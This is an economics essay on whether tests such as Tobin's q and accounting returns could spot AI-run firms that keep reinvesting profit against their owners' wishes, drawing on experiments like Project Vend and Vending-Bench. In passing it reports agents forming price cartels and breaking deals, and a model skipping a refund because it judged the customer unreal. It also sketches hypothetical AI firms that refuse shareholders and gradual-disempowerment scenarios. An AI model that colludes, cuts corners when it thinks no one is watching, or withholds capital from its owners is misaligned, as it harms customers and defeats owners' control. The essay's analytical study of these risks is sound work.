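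*This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*, from the investment blog Anomaly Investments, argues that companies are overinvesting, without accusing any manager of bad faith. Each company invests because it fears losing its business to the others, and together they build too much. Suppose four firms can each build a data centre for 100. If all four build, competition makes each centre worth only 80. But a firm that does not build when the others do loses 40 from its existing business. Building then costs its owners 20 and not building costs them 40, so every firm builds.

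Each firm's data centre adds 120 of value for 100 of spending, given what its rivals are doing, so its marginal q is 1.2. But the four firms together lose 80, so someone who owned shares in all of them would have wanted none to build. A test applied to any one firm would still indicate that its manager was serving that firm's shareholders well.

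## AI agents running businesses, and what the tests would show

Human managers still run the companies that are building data centres. AI agents have managed much smaller businesses since 2025, mostly in experiments, and few have earned any profit to retain or pay out. These businesses are still worth examining because their designers had to decide what goal to give an AI manager and how much control it should have.

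### A shop, a café and four radio stations

The best-known experiment is Project Vend, run by the AI company Anthropic with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems. For about a month in 2025, one of Anthropic's Claude models managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Its instructions, published in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, began "You are the owner of a vending machine". Under them, the agent had a starting balance, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with the customers, who were Anthropic's staff. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shelves for an hourly fee.

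The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It also sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It thus passed up a project that would have returned more than six dollars for each dollar spent, and took on others that returned less than one.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and another agent as chief executive. The chief executive set sales targets and ended one message with "Build the empire". The business expanded to New York and London, but people at Anthropic made that decision, because staff outside San Francisco felt left out. The shopkeeping agent couldn't make payments and had to check with a human before buying anything. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, though Anthropic suspected this was in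 spite of the chief executive. That agent approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused.

Andon Labs then moved on to larger businesses. It leased a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna, which also runs on Claude, $100,000 to open a store there. From 4 March to 22 June, the store took in $17,194 from 512 sales and spent $15,744 on running the AI models, on top of rent and stock, according to accounts in *Vending-Bench* by the company's co-founder, Petersson (2026). By September, $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

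In Stockholm, an agent running on Google's Gemini received $21,000 and instructions to run a profitable café. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. After the café had lost about $6,000, not counting fixed costs, Andon Labs replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that the café was still unprofitable and made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

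One of the GPT model's mistakes was a familiar investment error. When Andon Labs asked it to justify the café's opening hours, it concluded that they were the best ones because it had made no sales outside them, but the café had never been open outside them. Existing sales can't show what longer hours would earn, just as average q can't show what the next plant would earn.

Andon Labs also set up four radio stations, each run by a different AI model and given $20 to start (RAIN News, *Four AI radio stations demonstrate potential and peril*). Together they earned a few hundred dollars in about six months (Barrett Media, 2026). Petersson's chart of the Claude station's daily accounts shows spending rising whenever income did. The agent bought more songs as soon as an advertiser paid, which Petersson took as a sign that it was bad at long-term investment.

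If we count the songs as investment, the station's investment–cash flow sensitivity was probably high. But a station that starts with $20 has to wait for money before it can buy anything, so we can't tell from the accounts whether the agent was wasteful or short of finance.

### Owners in name only

The AI agents didn't own these businesses, even if their instructions said they did. Luna told Sherwood News that it owned and operated the store, but Andon Labs signed the lease and formally employs the store's two full-time workers, as Fortune (2026) reported. Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (2026) reports that when Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. The founders said in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that they weren't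 trying to build a chain of AI-run stores. The companies that set up the businesses could end the experiments, and any surplus would presumably belong to them.

The agents had a good deal of freedom within their budgets. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents made all the business decisions for its seven office vending machines, including what to stock and how much to charge. But as their designers describe them, none of these experiments made an agent choose between reinvesting a profit and paying it out. Any profit stayed in the business until the agent spent it.

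The same is true of Andon Labs' simulated version, in which an agent runs a vending business. *Vending-Bench* (2025), which introduced it, notes that the ability to acquire capital is useful for a business agent and necessary in many scenarios where AI becomes dangerous. Epoch AI explains that the current version scores an agent by its money balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in the competitive run described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

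This way of scoring penalizes payouts. An agent that paid its owners $2,000 halfway through the year and finished with $9,500 would rank below one that kept everything and finished with $11,000, though the first would have made $500 more. The scoring doesn't reward endless expansion, because only money counts. A sensible agent would therefore stop buying stock near the end of the year, whereas a real firm has no set date for a final count.

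Some commercial products give their agents a goal closer to growth. Y Combinator's *NanoCorp* advertises companies run by an agent that "maximizes revenues while trying to avoid bankruptcy". Baumol's sales-maximizing firm has a similar goal, but it must earn a minimum profit, which is a stricter limit than avoiding bankruptcy. In the earlier monopoly example, an agent that followed *NanoCorp*'s instruction literally would build five more plants than the owners wanted. The advertisement is weak evidence of what the agents do, but it suggests that someone could create a growth-seeking AI manager just by choosing a convenient target.

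Researchers could test for this directly. Petersson described copying a real business into a simulation, with its full history, and replaying the same moment many times. The team had already put one song request to four models 25 times each. Researchers could use this method to give a copied shop an unexpected $5,000, offer the agent a good project in half the runs and only bad ones in the rest, and let it send money to the owner at any time. This would resemble the lawsuit study, but with marginal q known in advance. An agent that had no good project and kept the money even after the owner asked for it would be behaving like a firm that retains capital beyond its profitable uses.

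Results from simulated businesses might not carry over to real ones. In one simulation, a Claude model reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customer wasn't real. Agents seem much less likely to notice that they are in a simulation when it copies a real business, at least for the first few steps, but a decision about dividends might take many more steps.

### Five firms that keep investing

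Without such an experiment, we have to work out what the two tests would show from the theory and from the evidence on ordinary firms. The table compares five imaginary firms, all with a cost of capital of 10%. The first three differ in familiar ways:

- In a boom with good returns, the firm earns 12% on its capital, old and new, and keeps half its profit.
- After valuations fall, a second boom firm turns out to earn only 8%, and investors expect it to stop expanding.
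- A human empire builder also earns 8%, but investors expect it to go on keeping half its profit.

The other two are self-expanding AI-run firms, one earning 8% and the other 12%. Investors see a 20% chance that each will start paying out half its profit like an ordinary firm, and expect no payouts otherwise. The values of q come from the payout formula used earlier.

| Firm | Average q | Accounting return on new investment | Cash-flow coefficient | Response to pressure from owners or bidders |
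|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom with good returns | 1.50 | 12% | Anything from 0 to well above 1, depending on how it borrows | Would cut spending, but owners have no reason to ask |
| Boom after valuations fall | 0.80 | 8% | Probably rises as outside money dries up | Cuts spending after a delay |
| Human empire builder | 0.67 | 8% | Positive if it relies on its own cash | Resists, but may give way to a takeover threat |
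| AI-run, poor projects | 0.13 | 8% | About 1 if it invests exactly what it earns, near 0 if it borrows freely | None |
| AI-run, good projects | 0.30 | 12% | Same as above | None |

The last two entries in the final column simply follow from the definition of a self-expanding firm. Nobody has observed one refusing a shareholder.

The cash-flow coefficient is the least useful column. It depends so much on whether the firm can borrow that almost any value is possible in almost any row.

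Average q is better, but it wouldn't distinguish the boom firm whose valuation has fallen from the human empire builder. Both firms earn 8%, and the gap between their q values, 0.80 and 0.67, is small compared with the errors in measuring q. An observer would have to wait, perhaps a year or more, to see which firm stopped expanding.

The human empire builder and the AI-run firm with poor projects look very different in the table only because investors doubt so strongly that the AI-run firm will pay out. If they put the chance of payouts at 90%, its q would be 0.60, and only its response to pressure would distinguish it from the human case. Even that response isn't unique to AI, since nonprofit hospitals and state-owned firms can also ignore such pressure.

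### Good projects that look bad

The two AI-run firms are hard to distinguish using market prices. A q of 0.30 could mean that a firm earns 12% and has a 20% chance of paying out, or that it earns 8% and has a 45% chance. Estimating marginal q doesn't help, because the usual method relies on the same prices.

Suppose each firm puts 100 into a new project. The good project earns 12 a year, which would be worth 120 to owners who were sure to receive it. If they have only a 20% chance of receiving it, they value it at 24, so the firm's market value rises by 24 and the estimated marginal q is 0.24. The bad project earns 8 a year and adds 16 to its firm's market value, for a marginal q of 0.16. Under Gugler, Mueller and Yurtoglu's interpretation, the good project appears to earn only 2.4%, compared with a cost of capital of 10%.

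The accounts would show the difference. If the first firm's yearly profit rises by 12 after it invests 100, its accounting return is 12%, regardless of what investors expect to receive. Both firms' owners need a way to get paid, but the second firm's owners also need it to stop building.

Accounting returns can also mislead. A data centre earns nothing while it is under construction, so a worthwhile investment boom can show poor returns for its first year or two, and a rise in profit may come from the old business rather than the new investment. AI managers may also distort returns by fixing prices. In the competitive version of Vending-Bench, agents repeatedly formed price cartels, although in the run that Claude Opus 5 won, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. A cartel that held would raise the return on a new plant without making the plant any more useful. In Critch's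 production web, where automated companies trade mostly with one another, the prices they agreed among themselves would largely determine their reported profits.

The tests would not flag an AI-run firm if investors trusted it to start payouts eventually. If such a firm earned 12%, its q would be 1.50, and it would look exactly like the boom firm in the first row. Its owners might even be getting rich on paper by selling shares to one another. The price would fall only after enough of them had asked for payouts and been refused.

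### Ten firms among ten thousand

Even a fairly accurate test would mostly flag the wrong firms if self-expanding AI-run firms were rare. If 10 out of 10,000 firms were of this kind, a test that flagged 80% of them and 10% of all other firms would flag 8 of them and 999 others. These numbers are invented and probably overstate the tests' accuracy.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
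| Self-expanding AI-run firms | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| All other firms | 999 | 8,991 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,007 | 8,993 | 10,000 |

Only 8 of the 1,007 flagged firms, or about one in 126, are the kind we are looking for. True flags would outnumber false ones only if the test flagged fewer than 0.08% of ordinary firms.

The false-flag rate also changes with the market. A test that flagged every company trading below book value would have flagged 43% of the large Japanese companies described earlier. At that rate, it would wrongly flag almost 4,300 of 9,990 ordinary firms. A crash could raise the rate similarly in other markets, just after a boom, when people would be most worried about overinvestment.

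It would help much more to know which firms let AI systems decide what happens to profit. If 200 of the 10,000 did, including all 10 self-expanding ones, applying the same test to just those 200 would give 8 true flags and 19 false ones. Nearly a third of the flagged firms would then be real cases, though the test itself would be no more accurate. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. This is a good reason to collect that statistic, since we would then at least know where to apply the test.

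### Waiting to see who stops

The best argument for the two tests is that they could be repeated. A low q in one year is weak evidence that a firm is retaining capital beyond profitable uses. The evidence is much stronger if q stays low for many years and the firm keeps expanding while its owners try to stop it.

Most of the ordinary spending sprees described earlier ended sooner. Telecoms carriers cut back when investors withdrew, some oil companies did so when a raider threatened them, and even Meta did so within months of its shareholders' complaints. But a self-expanding firm that earned 8% a year and reinvested all of it would double in nine years without paying its owners anything or raising money from them.

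Checking the 1,007 flagged firms again after five years could remove most of the false positives. If 95% of the falsely flagged firms had recovered, cut their spending or found new owners by then, about 50 would still be flagged. If 7 of the 8 real cases were also still flagged, they would make up 7 of the remaining 57 firms, or about one in eight. Someone could then examine all 57 individually, which would be impractical for 1,007.

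The absence of takeover bids would be another clue. If the AI-run firm with good projects has capital of 1,000, its market value is 300, but it would be worth 1,500 under an ordinary payout policy. Anyone who could buy control and change the policy would gain up to 1,200. If nobody tried for years, investors presumably would think that buying the shares didn't bring control. A foundation's charter or a state shareholding can also prevent shareholders from gaining control, but outsiders can look those up.

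The existing AI-run businesses would quickly fail this test of persistence. A firm can ignore its owners for long only if it earns a profit or finds a patient lender. Andon Labs didn't like how Gemini was running the café and replaced the model within a few months. The store can't continue indefinitely either, because it depends on its initial $100,000.

Persistence also takes years to observe. In Critch's story, people agree on the problem too late to do anything about it. A test that needs five or ten years of data would be more useful for an isolated rogue company than for a change that affected the whole economy at once.

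### Firms the tests can't reach

A private firm has no share price, so outsiders can't calculate its q. They therefore can't use q to test the store, the café or the three small businesses that Skyfall AI bought. Investors sometimes put a price on a private company when it raises money, but those prices are infrequent and come from people who have chosen to invest. A firm that finances itself from profit may never be priced this way. Anyone allowed to see the books could still use accounting returns.

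A large listed group can hide a self-expanding unit. Suppose the unit is an AI-run subsidiary with capital of 500, which investors value at 0.30 per unit of capital because they expect never to see its profits. It is then worth 150. If the rest of the group has capital of 10,000 and a q of 1.50, it is worth 15,000, and the whole group has a q of 15,150/10,500, or about 1.44. The subsidiary could be several times as large before the group's q looked unusual. The group's cash-flow coefficient and accounting return would also blend the subsidiary with the rest of the group.

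Neither test shows who makes the decisions, and job titles can overstate or understate an AI's role. Luna accepted the description "de facto CEO", but a clerk at the store said it was almost as if he ran the place and the AI had a checklist. At another company, a human chief executive might approve every investment an AI system recommends and never read the proposals, and the filings would name only the human.

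It would be more useful to ask who can approve a payment, declare a dividend, replace the manager or shut the system down. In Project Vend, the agent couldn't pay for its own inventory. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, an agent meant to run any company without human help, and gave it access to banking, email and phone. Pion is still a research preview with a waiting list. Its customers could presumably take the bank account back, and checking whether they can would be easier than inferring it from q.
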